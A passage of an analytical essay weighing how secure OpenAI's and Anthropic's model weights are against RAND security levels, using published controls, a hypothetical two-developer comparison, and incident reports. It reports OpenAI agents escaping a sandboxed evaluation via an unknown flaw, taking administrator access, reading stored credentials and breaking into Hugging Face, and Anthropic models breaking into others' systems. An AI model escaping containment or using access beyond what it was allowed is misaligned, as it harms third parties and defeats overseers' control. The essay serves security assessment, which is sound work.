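Stein-Perlman didn't present his guess as a formal argument. To get from OpenAI's published texts to a security level, however, one needs something like this:

1. The controls OpenAI has published are the controls it has in place.
2. Those controls match RAND's SL2 benchmark and go little further.
3. A system that matches a level's benchmark is at that level.
4. Therefore OpenAI is at about SL2.

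OpenAI's actual controls probably differ somewhat from the ones it has published. The company deliberately withholds some details, and press reports in 2025 described stricter internal rules than its own documents did. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was adding "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", so the list it had published in May was out of date.

A published control can also cover less than readers assume. In the same month, OpenAI said that its monitoring of models had focused on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or every use of a model with tools. Outside analysts can therefore underestimate a company's security because some controls are unpublished and overestimate it because published controls have gaps, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

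OpenAI's list doesn't closely match RAND's SL2 benchmark, which includes 256-bit keys, a ban on storing weights on laptops, logs that nobody can edit, and a way to block or find stray copies. OpenAI's main texts mention encryption and logs but don't confirm any of these four details. But OpenAI also describes approval by more than one person and limits on access to model parameters through interfaces, which resemble measures that RAND introduces at SL3. "SL2 or slightly better" is a reasonable summary, but the list doesn't establish that OpenAI meets the whole SL2 benchmark or that it falls short of SL3.

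Meeting RAND's benchmarks for a security level also doesn't reliably show that a system has reached that level. Mitch and colleagues describe the benchmarks as preliminary and say that these measures "roughly achieve" the levels. An inspector who confirmed that OpenAI met every SL2 requirement would still need to test whether the system stopped the attackers that SL2 is meant to stop.

### Two developers with the same list

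Suppose two fictional developers, Larch and Rowan, each publish OpenAI's exact list of controls, and every sentence is true of both. The table shortens five entries and shows what they might mean at each company.

| Published claim | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are encrypted in storage and in transit | Approved engineers can decrypt and copy the file | Only reviewed programs can decrypt it |
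| Access requires multi-party approval | A teammate agrees; 900 people have access | Security staff and an executive agree; 25 people have access |
| Outgoing traffic is restricted by default | Approved destinations include a public file-storage service | No approved destination accepts uploads, and hardware limits total output |
| Staff monitor for unusual activity | Large transfers are normal and raise no alarm | An unexpected transfer stops within minutes |
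| Outside teams test the defences | They start from the public internet | They start with an employee's credentials and still fail to get the weights |

If Larch also meets the rest of the SL2 benchmark, it could be a typical SL2 company. It can probably stop an opportunistic hacker, but a bribed engineer could send a whole model to the file-storage service without raising an alarm. Rowan could plausibly stop both that engineer and a criminal gang, which would put it at SL3. Rowan also limits output in hardware, which RAND doesn't require until SL4.

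A third company could publish the same list and be below SL2, because nothing in OpenAI's statements rules out a forgotten copy of the weights on a laptop. The list is evidence against the weakest security, such as leaving the weights unencrypted, but it is consistent with a wide range of security levels. To narrow that range, OpenAI would have to disclose where it stands on the points that separate Larch from Rowan, such as how many people have access and whether approved users can copy the file.

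### The intrusion of 2023

Security incidents test a company's actual systems, so they can reveal things that a list of security measures can't. But an incident lowers the estimate of the company's security level only if the attacker was of a type that level is meant to stop and got past defences that protect the model weights.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. The system was an internal forum, and the intrusion became public only in 2024. It is weak evidence about the security of OpenAI's weights in 2026, because messages and weights are different assets and the intrusion happened before OpenAI published its first detailed account of its research security.

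The intrusion reveals more about how OpenAI protected its methods. Dean thought that even a fairly amateur attacker might steal important insights from a leading AI company, for example by sending one employee a deceptive email or paying an office cleaner $5,000. A leak from a staff forum is consistent with his view, since a few paragraphs can reveal a useful method.

OpenAI kept the intrusion private until the following year, so the lack of any report that someone stole its weights is only modest evidence that nobody has. The company itself might not know of a theft, because a thief would copy the file and leave the original in place.

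### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had written in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it ran models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default".

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says that about two months before the company disclosed the attack on 21 July, models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI published its framework in May, so the control may already have been failing when OpenAI described it.

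The incident is consistent with OpenAI's sentence. The agents had to break out of a sandbox, so one existed, and "by default" allows exceptions. The framework also mainly covers models that customers use, while this was an internal evaluation. OpenAI had claimed that a barrier existed without giving evidence that it would hold, and in this case it failed. Similar claims from any company warrant the same caution.

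The incident is only indirect evidence about weight theft. Not For Private Gain says the agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems, read hundreds of stored credentials, and copied private code from Hugging Face. It doesn't mention any theft of OpenAI's weights.

A human intruder with the same access would have had a good starting point for finding the weights. They might still have failed if none of the credentials gave access to the weight storage, or if even an administrator needed a colleague's approval. They would also have needed a much faster outbound connection. An attacker can control a break-in elsewhere by sending very little data, but sending out a two-terabyte model at ten kilobytes a second would take more than six years.

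The slow response is more worrying. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the attack until a week after it happened. A thief could copy a whole model in that time, even under a fairly tight bandwidth cap. OpenAI might have noticed a transfer that large much sooner, since an alarm on weight storage could work even when the monitoring of agents fails. But according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had earlier, on 27 June, linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Faster alarms wouldn't have helped much if the people receiving them had let the activity continue.

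Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI later said, based on its own retrospective tests, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, its customer products had protections that the internal evaluation lacked. This is reassuring about the products, but it does not show that the weights were secure, because a thief can choose the least protected copy.

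The escape suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI was below SL3. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and their environment probably lacked the second layer of defence that RAND's SL3 benchmark requires against such flaws. However, RAND's levels are for systems that hold weights, and this environment may have had different rules. It is also unclear which of RAND's attacker classes best fits roughly 1,200 cooperating AI agents. If they were closer to a state operation than to a criminal gang, an SL3 company might also have failed to contain them.

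OpenAI has since strengthened its research environment, so the incident is better evidence about its security in July than about its security now.

### Outside judgements of Anthropic

Anthropic says which attackers it aims to stop, so outsiders can assess its claim directly instead of guessing a security level. AI Lab Watch called the claimed protection adequate "if true", apart from the disputed exclusion of insiders. Its post has no test results for Anthropic's systems, so it supports Anthropic's choice of target but doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached it.

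Dean gave Anthropic the same level as OpenAI, using the same assumption about staff access. His estimate was for December 2024, about five months before Anthropic announced that ASL-3 was in force, so it isn't evidence for or against that announcement.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats one of Anthropic's controls, software allowlisting, as an SL4 measure. It also describes Anthropic's limits on outgoing bandwidth as progress towards SL4, although Anthropic enforces them through its network and RAND calls for hardware enforcement. The essay says that OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less about them. Anthropic's longer list of controls can't prove that it meets a particular security level, for the same reasons that OpenAI's can't. It rules out more possibilities, though, because a company with no limit on large transfers, like Larch, couldn't truthfully publish it.

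The same essay says that several lapses at Anthropic in 2026 show a "low baseline security posture". In March, a misconfigured website system revealed information about the model Mythos Preview early, and Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview, which had restricted access, through a contractor. None of these incidents was a theft of weights. The contractor incident is the most relevant because it involved a failure to control a partner's access, but using a model through someone else's access is very different from copying its weights.

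These lapses cast some doubt on the essay's view that frontier companies are broadly at SL3, though Anthropic could protect its weights much more carefully than its website. If the essay counts such lapses against Anthropic, it should also explain what evidence places the industry at SL3.

Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain says this happened after Anthropic accidentally left them in an environment without a sandbox, and calls OpenAI's incident arguably more serious in its scope, sophistication and impact. That seems a fair judgement of the harm, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's security was better, because OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier that Anthropic's models didn't face.
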